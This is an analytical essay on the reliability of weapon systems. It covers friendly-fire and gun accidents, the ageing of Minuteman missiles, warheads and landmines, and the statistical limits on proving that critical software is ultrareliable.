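The defence minister told parliament that the crews had set the guns to manual, aimed them at ground targets and clamped the barrels in place (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Computerised limits on the guns' movement applied only in electric mode. Early speculation had blamed the computer. ITWeb reported claims by Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, that the manufacturer had warned that the guns were not designed for fully automatic control and that South Africa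 had automated them anyway.

A board of inquiry later found a broken connection between the selector lever for the hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same kind of pin had failed in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police both ruled out human negligence and software as causes.

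The inspection makes the mechanical explanation credible because it also found sheared pins in guns that had not run out of control. If these faults were scattered randomly among the 48 guns, any group of eight had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Yet two days before the accident, another battery had fired 4,000 to 6,400 rounds from eight guns in the same exercise without trouble. A sheared pin therefore probably needed some other condition, perhaps connected with the repair, to cause an accident.

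A broken pin allowed the gun to turn, but mechanical end-stops should have confined it to a safe arc and cut its power if it went too far. Young said that these did not seem to have been in place. An opposition politician quoted in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* asked why the static safety pins had not held. The army had finished its report by January 2008 but had not published it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). These findings therefore come from the minister's summary and cannot be checked against the evidence.

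Accounts differ on how many shots the gun fired and how quickly. The minister's published statement describes 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the 15 to 20 shots as taking an eighth of a second. That would require one barrel to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute, which is implausible for a gun of this size. On the available evidence, the accident was a mechanical breakdown in a gun set to manual, although it is often described as a robot gun turning on its crew.

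On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the losses that day to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested ground-based missiles. By the next day, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the case suspected a piloted Kuwaiti fighter. Anyone who had counted the losses as an error by an automatic system, based on the first report, would have had to remove them a day later.

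### The USS Gettysburg and its own side's jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night, sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown". Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

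Several systems that could have identified the jets were not working properly. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know. Link 16, a radio network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the group's radar aircraft had radar trouble and that the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

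The operators did not know about the fault, so they could have mistaken weak evidence for strong evidence. Suppose one in ten unidentified objects approaching the ship is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. Suppose also that a working IFF system gets no reply from 2 per cent of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. By Bayes' rule, an object that does not reply has an 85 per cent chance of being a missile. If faults mean that 40 per cent of friendly aircraft seem not to reply, the chance is only 22 per cent. Operators who thought the equipment was working would still assume it was 85 per cent.

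Investigators found that the captain had little grasp of the situation by then and that his team could not help him regain it. They called the decision to fire imprudent and judged that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. The Navy replaced the captain about a month later.

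The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention faulty equipment, which the investigation also lists among the causes. Senior officers told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the incident.

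### Ding's argument about software development

Ding, a political scientist, thinks that accident inquiries focus on events too late in a weapon's history. He counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Military officers usually staff such inquiries, and in Ding's view they prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the system. His count shows what the inquiry examined, but does not show that RCA caused the accident.

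Ding himself attributes the accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, a contractor works through requirements, design, programming and testing in order, and the people who will operate the system have little say until near the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents because it produces confusing displays, leaves developers unaware of how crews will really use the equipment, and reveals problems only when they cost too much to correct.

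In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems, argued that the Aegis display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. By his account, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. A GAO review, which appeared three weeks after the shootdown but drew on earlier interviews, also criticised the tests of Aegis because crews could often guess when a simulated attack would come and from which direction.

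Older explanations fit parts of these cases. Perrow's normal accident theory accounts well for the reused track number and the false missile tracks of 2003, since both came from unexpected interactions between parts. Researchers who study how crews organise their work would point to the inexperience of the Patriot operators, or to an officer on the Vincennes who reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes. Ding replies that even expert crews would have struggled to decide within a minute when they had a bad display or a wrong identification. This reply is most convincing for the Patriot's IFF, because the Army already knew about the fault and better training could not have fixed it.

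It is less convincing for the Gettysburg. A better-organised crew could have passed on word of the IFF fault and stopped firing sooner, but the fault seems to have been in software used across the fleet, the kind of problem Ding describes.

Ding also uses Dhahran as an example, and there the evidence is mixed. He is right that the developers misunderstood how crews ran the battery. But a modification to adapt the old program to a new threat stopped the clock errors from cancelling out, and the Army modified the software six times during the conflict. Programmers produced the correction within days of receiving data from users, but it was then delayed in delivery. Faster cycles of feedback and repair might have exposed the fault sooner, but they also give programmers more chances to introduce new faults.

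American military software has typically followed the waterfall method, so finding it behind several accidents does not show that it causes more of them than another method would. For comparison, Ding offers a planning program that Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit, developed with constant feedback from users. When the program began to fail under 2,627 flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team repaired it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission, and that continuous updating may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control. A fairer test would compare similar weapons built by the two methods over many years of use.

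### Faults that repeat in every copy

A design fault in an automatic weapon can cause the same mistake in every copy whenever the same conditions arise, whereas a crew that misjudges one aircraft may judge the next one correctly. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that large numbers of autonomous weapons of one type could therefore fail together and fire on their own side. He defines autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets on their own.

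Scharre measures the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it. If a person must approve each attack, the weapon waits for approval before the next one, and a mistake can end with one target. If a person only supervises, the weapon continues until that person notices the problem and intervenes. With no supervision, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition. If a faulty battery fired at one wrong target every 30 seconds, it could fire at ten in the five minutes its crew took to stop it, which is about as long as the carrier group's watch went without ordering a cease-fire. Ten batteries with the same fault, in the same conditions, could fire at 100.

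Human mistakes can also repeat. The Gettysburg's crew acted on the same false belief twice within about a minute, and the Patriot crews of 2003 relied on a common design with poor IFF. In both cases a person reviewed the computer's identification before launch but had little other information with which to question it. Human approval is a strong safeguard only when the person can check the target without relying on the faulty equipment.

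The main argument for automatic firing is that it can stop attacks too fast for people to stop. Scharre accepts that an automatic system may outperform a person under normal conditions, though it may fail badly in a situation its programmers did not anticipate. He recommends combining people and machines where possible.

The balance between the two risks depends on how often attacks come. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship's defences stop 95 per cent of missiles in automatic mode and 70 per cent when a person must approve each shot. Suppose also that automatic mode raises wrongful firings from one to five per 10,000 friendly flights. In a month with ten attacking missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, automatic mode would stop 2.5 more missiles on average and cause 0.4 more wrongful firings. Over years of standby with 100,000 friendly flights and no attacks, it would cause 40 more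 wrongful firings without stopping any missiles.

These figures are a reason to keep automatic fire switched off until an attack is likely. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown, so a ship in the Red Sea had good reason to be ready to fire quickly. But when an attack is likely, many friendly aircraft are also in the air and crews expect missiles, as they did in Iraq in 2003 and on the Gettysburg.

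## What decades of standby do to a weapon system

A nuclear missile can wait decades for its only launch, whereas a ship may fire its air defences many times in one deployment. While the missile waits, seals harden, suppliers close and the people who built it retire. Some faults show up at once because the part is in use. The guidance system of a Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, runs all the time, and the launch crew can monitor it. The rocket motor does nothing until launch, so a crack in its fuel can go unnoticed for years.

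### Proof tests

Engineers look for dormant faults with proof tests, in which they make a waiting part do its job, or as much of it as they safely can. Assume that a part has a constant failure rate λ and that technicians test it every T hours, repairing at once anything they find broken. The chance that the part has failed t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. That chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is half the final value:

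average unavailability ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A part's unavailability is the share of time in which it would not work if needed. A part that fails on average once per 100,000 hours is unavailable about 4 per cent of the time if technicians test it every year, and about 0.4 per cent if they test it every month. If nobody tests it for 30 years, the probability that it has failed by the end is about 93 per cent. The approximation for unavailability, λT/2 (half the failure rate times the test interval), is not valid over such a long interval, where it would give an impossible 131 per cent.

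The formula also assumes that a test detects every fault. If 10 per cent of failures are of kinds the test cannot detect, these accumulate at one per million hours, however often technicians repeat the test. After 30 years, the part has a 23 per cent chance of having failed in one of these ways.

### Why more testing is not always better

A weapon usually has to come off alert while technicians test it. If each test takes τ hours, testing adds about τ/T to the unavailability. The total, λT/2 + τ/T, is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For the same part and a test of eight hours, the best interval is about 1,265 hours, or 53 days.

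| Time between tests | Failed without anyone knowing | Off alert for the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| One month | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 53 days | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| One year | 4.4% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

Weekly tests are slightly worse than yearly ones here, because the time lost to testing outweighs the faults caught early.

Technicians can also leave a part broken after testing it. If this happens in one test in 200 and the next test reveals the damage, the part is unavailable for an extra 0.5 per cent of the time, however often it is tested. More frequent tests cause more mistakes but reveal each one sooner, and the two effects cancel.

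In May 2014, a Minuteman III at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming stopped working during a diagnostic test. Air Force Global Strike Command (2016) reported that the head of the maintenance team took a step that was not in his technical instructions, and about $1.8 million of damage followed. He had been properly trained for the task. Tests can also cause false alarms, as in November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live screens.

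Some tests wear parts out or destroy them. Starting a standby diesel engine from cold strains it, and fully testing an igniter or a rocket motor uses it up. Engineers therefore test a sample of igniters and motors and infer the condition of the rest, but every test leaves fewer to keep in service.

### How failure rates change with age

Engineers call the pattern of early failures, a steady rate and late wear-out the "bathtub curve". The Weibull distribution can describe each of these phases. It gives the chance of failure by age t as

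F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)ᵏ)

Here η is the age by which 63 per cent of parts have failed. The failure rate falls with age if k is less than 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is greater than 1.

Early failure records can be misleading when parts wear out with age. In a Weibull model with a shape parameter (k) of 3 and a scale parameter (η) of 60 years, only 0.5 per cent of parts fail in the first ten years, but 26 per cent have failed by 40 years and 91 per cent by 80 years. An engineer who assumed that the first decade's failure rate stayed constant would expect only about 4 per cent to fail in 80 years.

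Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines reported in 1978 that only about 4 per cent of the aircraft parts they examined followed the bathtub curve. About 68 per cent had a high failure rate when new and a steady one afterwards, and 89 per cent showed no wear-out phase. Replacing a sound part of the most common kind on a fixed schedule makes failure more likely, because the new part starts with a high failure rate. These findings do not apply directly to missiles, because airlines use their parts every day and discard many of them before they are old, whereas a part in a silo may stay in place long enough to wear out.

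### Obsolete parts, lost knowledge and changed surroundings

Physical ageing is only one way a weapon deteriorates. Rubber, propellant and capacitors change chemically even when unused, and engineers can often measure the change and replace the part.

The equipment around a weapon also ages. In May 2008, a fire broke out at a Minuteman site near F. E. Warren. The *United States Air Force Missile Accident Investigation Board Report* records that the site lost commercial power that day. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fire at Minuteman Site*, investigators blamed hydrogen that had built up because of a malfunction. The fire did about $1 million of damage but did not reach the missile.

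A part becomes obsolete when it can no longer be supplied, even if the installed copies still work. If a chip's maker has closed, the next chip to fail cannot be replaced with an identical one. A modern substitute must then work with the decades-old equipment around it, and any mistake in its design is repeated in every copy.

Knowledge disappears when people leave without passing it on. The Air Force takes about six years to fully train a missile maintainer. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that the Pentagon attributes the rising cost of Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, partly to an "atrophied" missile industry. Companies that go decades without designing a land-based missile lose the engineers who know how to do it.

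Software does not wear out, and a program given the same input will do the same thing after 30 years. But the conditions its programmers assumed can change, as when Patriot crews left a battery running far longer than its clock allowed. Machine-learning models have a similar weakness in situations unlike those in their training data.

### The Minuteman III

The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and planned to keep it for ten years. It now has 400 of the missiles on alert in 450 silos and has repeatedly extended their service life, replacing propellant and guidance equipment. It once planned to retire the last of them in 2036, but GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) warns that they may have to serve through 2050, 80 years after the first deployment.

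The extension follows from delays to Sentinel. The Air Force originally expected an initial force of the new missiles in 2029 but now expects it in the early 2030s, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). The first test flight has slipped by about four years to March 2028. The original cost estimate was about $77.7 billion, and the Pentagon's 2024 estimate for a restructured programme was $140.9 billion. New cost figures were still not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

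Program officials told GAO that keeping the Minuteman III until 2050 is feasible, and that the missile itself is performing well and they have enough missiles. They were less sure about electrical equipment on the ground, where components such as diodes, resistors and capacitors "could degrade to unacceptable levels". Four years earlier, the head of US Strategic Command had said there was "no more margin" to keep the missile in service, according to *GAO*, an Arms Control Association article on the audit. Engineers may have learned more since then, or officials may have become more optimistic because Sentinel was late. The public cannot tell which, because the Pentagon classified GAO's detailed list of risks.

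Flight tests provide some of the best evidence. Crews take a missile from its silo, remove the warhead and launch the missile from Vandenberg in California towards a range in the Pacific. Most announced launches have succeeded. Controllers destroyed missiles in flight after malfunctions in July 2018 and November 2023, and in May 2021 a launch stopped before the missile left the silo. These failures are too few to show whether reliability is declining.

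The tests also use up scarce parts. In March 2020 the defense secretary allowed the Air Force to fly fewer missiles each year to save parts for later tests. Program officials expect to need flight tests until 2045, but when GAO finished its audit in 2025 the Air Force had no plan for testing after 2030.

Fewer flights make a decline harder to notice. If reliability fell from 95 to 85 per cent, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of seeing at most one failure in 20 flights, and a 54 per cent chance in ten. Flights from Vandenberg also provide little information about the power supplies and cables at the operational silos, which include the ground equipment officials were least sure about.

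### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The missiles made up one-ninth of the land-based force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). In Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010), an Air Force spokesman said that five underground control centres took turns checking the missiles' condition, and that one of them began transmitting out of turn. The spokesman compared the result to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

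Investigators traced the 2010 failure to a replacement circuit card that sat an eighth of an inch short of its proper position. Maintenance had introduced the fault, and the Air Force had seen the same problem in 1998. Burns (2013), in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, reports that some recommendations from the 1998 incident had never taken effect. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were level. The investigators thought this check might have prevented the 2010 failure.

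The outage was a common-cause failure, in which one badly seated card put all 50 missiles out of contact. Routine experience had given little warning of it. John Noonan, a former launch officer, had lost contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts of 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the causes had been independent and each missile had been out of contact 1 per cent of the time, the probability of all 50 being out together would have been one in 10¹⁰⁰.

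Officials said that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that an airborne control centre could have launched them on the president's order. Noonan called the loss of contact "a big deal" and a serious reliability problem. Nothing in the public account suggests that it made an unauthorized launch more likely, which the "never" half of the always/never rule forbids. But it weakened the "always" half, the assurance that missiles will launch when ordered. For 45 minutes a ninth of the force depended on a backup aircraft, and such aircraft had stopped flying round the clock in 1990. Security teams needed several hours to inspect all 50 sites.

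### Warheads without nuclear tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its laboratories had to find other ways to judge ageing warheads. Every year, technicians take some warheads of each type from the stockpile, dismantle them and examine the parts. They remove the nuclear material from other warheads and add instruments before these fly on test missiles. Physicists compare the findings with computer models and with data from more than 1,000 past explosions. Each year, the laboratory directors report whether they think a nuclear test is necessary.

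For many years the usual sample was 11 warheads of each type a year. If a tenth of the warheads had a visible defect, two years of sampling would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9²²). If one in 100 had the defect, the chance would be only 20 per cent. Sampling works well for design faults and widespread ageing, but a rare defect could go undetected for years.

The plutonium core, or pit, is among the hardest parts to replace. Plutonium damages itself as it decays. Each decaying atom throws out a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking other atoms out of place, and over time the helium gathers in tiny bubbles. To see the effects sooner, scientists made samples containing some plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as the main isotope, plutonium-239. A mixture with 5 per cent plutonium-238 decays nearly 15 times as fast as pure plutonium-239, so in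 four years it goes through almost 60 years' worth of plutonium-239 decay.

In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed research on the ageing of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. It concluded that the pits in most types of warhead would last at least 100 years. In 2012 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported no unexpected problems in samples artificially aged to the equivalent of about 150 years of decay. These results make a sudden decline unlikely, but artificial ageing cannot speed up every process equally. Corrosion, for example, depends on time and the surrounding chemicals as well as on radiation damage. In 2019 JASON called for more research on ageing and for the United States to resume making pits as quickly as possible.

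A factory can lose the ability to make something it once made routinely, as happened with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee produced it until 1989. When engineers needed more to refurbish the W76, they found few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. They built a new facility, but its first batches lacked the right properties because a modern cleaning step removed an impurity the material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records might not have been enough. By 2009, according to congressional auditors, the problem had cost $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year.

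### Mines that outlast wars

A mine left in the ground remains dangerous for as long as it works. If 2 per cent of the mines still working failed each year, 36 per cent would still be live after 50 years. Real rates depend on the design and the soil, and corrosion can make a mine harder to set off or more sensitive. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which covers new use of mines as well as the danger from old ones.

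American designers used two mechanisms to try to stop landmines from staying live. A timer detonates the mine after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if it fails, the battery that the mine needs to fire runs down within 120 days. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) gives the Pentagon's claimed success rates as 99.99 per cent for the timer and at least 99.999 per cent for the battery. If the two fail independently, at most one mine in a billion should stay live. *Landmine Policy*, a 2020 Pentagon statement by Mercado, puts the figure at six in a million, 6,000 times higher. Faults that affect both mechanisms could explain the gap, as could different test data. By the rule of three, confirming even the higher figure by testing alone would mean testing half a million mines without one staying live.

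The 1991 Gulf War was a large but untidy field test. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, of which about 12 would have remained intact at the claimed failure rate. POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq* reports that a clearance contractor found 1,977 in one of seven sectors of Kuwait. Even if no others remained anywhere, the failure rate would be 1.7 per cent, nearly 170 times the claimed rate. Hansard (1994) records a minister telling parliament that the British company Royal Ordnance found 146 in another clearance area and destroyed them without checking their condition.

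The Department of Defense accused GAO of relying on assertion and speculation, and disputed the contractor's report. GAO replied that the department had offered no data to challenge the main finding, that a very large number of dud mines and bomblets remained. An intact mine may never have armed, or its battery may already have run down, so 1.7 per cent is not the share that could still explode. The count is strong evidence against the claim for the timer, but little evidence about the battery. Clearance teams still had to treat every mine as live.

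Even so, the mechanisms make a large difference. At the Kuwait rate, about 170 of 10,000 mines would remain intact, before subtracting those disabled by flat batteries. Without the mechanisms, if 2 per cent of the working mines failed each year, about 3,600 would still be live after 50 years.

American landmine policy now depends heavily on self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. In 2022 the United States gave up using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*. In December 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, replaced that policy with interim rules that set no geographic limits. Every activated mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature that deactivates it. The armed services must also keep checking their stored mines,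 particularly the reliability of these two features. The department ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days.

In March 2026, images from Iran appeared to show American Gator anti-vehicle mines near villages. In April, Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether US forces had used them and what the current policy was. Their last known combat use before then was in 1991, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*. If the identification is right, a careful count of intact mines in Iran could, 35 years after Kuwait, again test the claimed failure rates.

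## What tests and proofs can show before a system is used

The intact mines in Kuwait were strong evidence against a claimed failure rate, but that evidence came only after American forces had scattered 118,000 mines. Before using a system, armed forces need to know how far to trust it. The usual evidence comes from tests of the finished system, knowledge of how engineers built it, and mathematical proofs about its software.

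### A million years for one failure

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait for a very reliable system to fail once. In a life test, testers run n copies under realistic conditions, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures. If one copy runs for an average of μ hours before failing, the expected length of the test is

D = μ × r / n

In their example, a system is allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If it only just meets this requirement, its mean time to failure, μ, is about ten billion hours.

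| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Stopping a test at the first failure also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. If testers accepted every system that ran without failing for the required mean time between failures, they would reject 63 per cent of systems that just met the requirement and accept 14 per cent of those with twice the permitted failure rate.

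Testing is practical for more modest requirements. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence. The table converts these hours into years.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
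| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

Testers who run 100 copies of a system for a few years can support a claim of about one failure in a million hours, but ultrahigh reliability requires no more than one in ten million.

### Removing bugs until failures become rare

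Programmers normally repair a program each time it fails in testing, so its reliability improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate after the latest repair. Such a model might seem able to establish failure rates too low to measure.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 11 per cent of inputs at the second stage of repair and on 0.08 per cent at the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gives

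ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415k

where p is the chance of failure per input and k is the number of bugs removed. Each repair cuts the chance of failure to about a quarter of what it was.

For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the requirement in the example allows fewer than three failures per million billion inputs. According to the model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it. The 23rd would cause a failure once in about 107 trillion inputs, so testers would wait an average of 340,000 years to see it. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

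The same difficulty arises with any choice of curve, because a bug that causes one failure in N inputs takes about N inputs to find. Programmers therefore cannot quickly remove the rare bugs that separate a good program from an extremely reliable one. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that a trend seen over six repairs would continue while the failure rate fell by another factor of nearly 300 billion.

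### Systems that testers can cover quickly

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives few inputs in service and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes R hours, the system receives K inputs an hour, the mission lasts t hours and the permitted chance of failure is P, the expected time to the first failure is

D ≈ R × K × t / P

The table keeps the same requirement and assumes that each test takes a tenth of a second.

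| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They expected the exception to help little in practice because testers cannot choose how many inputs a system receives, slow systems usually do longer calculations, and somebody has to check every answer. It may still matter for some parts of a weapon. A warning computer receives sensor data all day, but the program that checks launch codes in a lock may receive an input only during an exercise. Fast testing could provide strong evidence about that program, but none about how a fire or a damaged wire would affect the lock.

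Testers can try every possible input to a small enough program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes such tests at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control program already in service. The test equipment ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, which 32 cores could test in under four hours. Adding one 32-bit number to the inputs would extend the test to 1.8 million years.

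Ashmore also suggests testing every input that requires action, even when there are too many possible inputs to test them all. This could suit a program that shuts down a weapon under certain conditions, although it would not reveal needless shutdowns.

Trying every input once is enough only if the program does not remember earlier inputs. A Patriot battery restarted before each test would have tracked every simulated Scud, because the fault at Dhahran depended on how long the clock had been running. Testers also need a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer, called an oracle. Ashmore's oracle was a formal specification that a computer could run, so any mistake in the specification would also have been in the oracle.

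### When the enemy chooses the inputs

A test result applies only to the operational profile that testers used, meaning the mix of situations and how often each occurs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in service must be identical to the one in the test records, not merely similar. Some critical programs stop their normal function and enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. If the maker's records leave out that combination but a customer's inputs occasionally include it, the customer will see failures that a long and accurate record gave no reason to expect.

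How closely the test inputs must match those in service depends on the failure rate being claimed. If a share d of the inputs in service are unlike anything in the test, the chance of failure rises by at most d, even if the program fails on all of them. A mismatch of one input in 10,000 would raise a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 by at most a tenth, but it could make a system that is claimed to fail once in a billion inputs fail about 100,000 times as often.

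Some dependencies are hard to find even for people who look for them. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had deliberately avoided using satellite navigation signals in a moderately critical program and assured assessors that it did not rely on them. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

An enemy influences which inputs a weapon system receives in use. A fault that random testing would trigger once in a million inputs may never matter in peacetime, but an enemy who discovers the input that triggers it can supply that input every time. Statistical testing gives no protection against this, because its results are valid only if the test inputs are drawn from the same mix that the system will meet in use.

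### Combining tests with other evidence

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They also consider how earlier products performed, how carefully the developers worked, and what analysis of the design revealed. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reviewed these kinds of evidence in 1993 and concluded that combining them could support stronger claims than testing alone, but could not establish ultrahigh reliability for complex software.

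*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, so reviewers reconsidered the safety of the whole plant. They found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted this less strict figure on the evidence of careful development and analysis, and extensive tests supported it after they had licensed the reactor.

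The engineers at Sizewell B solved the problem by relying less on the software. This approach requires a simpler system that can do the essential job, which a reactor has because shutting down is usually safe.

Ashmore shows why a modest, honest estimate of a program's reliability is more useful than assuming the program is perfect. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part can cause an accident by itself once in 100,000 uses. If engineers treat the program as practically perfect, the third part seems to be the main danger. But if the program and the mechanical part each fail once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. The pair is then the greater danger, and money for improvements should go there.

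### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule can combine an expert's judgment with test results, but the usual method requires the expert to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few experts can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, experts state only the beliefs they can defend, and the analyst finds the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

Bishop and colleagues take an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. Let y be the claimed limit, 0.0005, and x the doubt, 0.01. The worst case is a program that fails exactly at the limit if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

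y(1 − x) + x ≈ 0.0105

or about one in 95. Nearly all of this comes from the doubt. If the expert claimed that the program never failed, with the same confidence, the result would still be 0.01.

Successful demands soon rule out a program that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate high enough to be dangerous but low enough to have gone unseen in n demands, and its excess over y is about 1/n. For large n, the chance of failure on the next demand is then at most about

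y + x / [(1 − x) × e × n]

The table gives the exact results for three sets of beliefs about the same limit.

| Demands without failure | 90% confident in the limit | 99% confident in the limit | 99% confident in the limit, and 90% that there are no faults at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

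No amount of testing brings the result below the original limit of 0.0005 without some belief that the program might be perfect. Bishop and colleagues think experts may find it easier to justify a chance of perfection for a very simple program than a tiny failure rate for a complex one. This is the reasoning behind the simple backup channel, which might contain no faults.

Much of the risk of a new system can come from the possibility that its safety assessment is wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claim of one failure in a billion demands, held with 99 per cent confidence. They assume that if the claim is false, the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion,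 with the same confidence, would hardly reduce that chance.

A less ambitious second claim helps more. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 per cent of new airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight and that the rest have a one in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model would face a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If separate evidence showed that even the worse models had no more than a one in 10,000 chance, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

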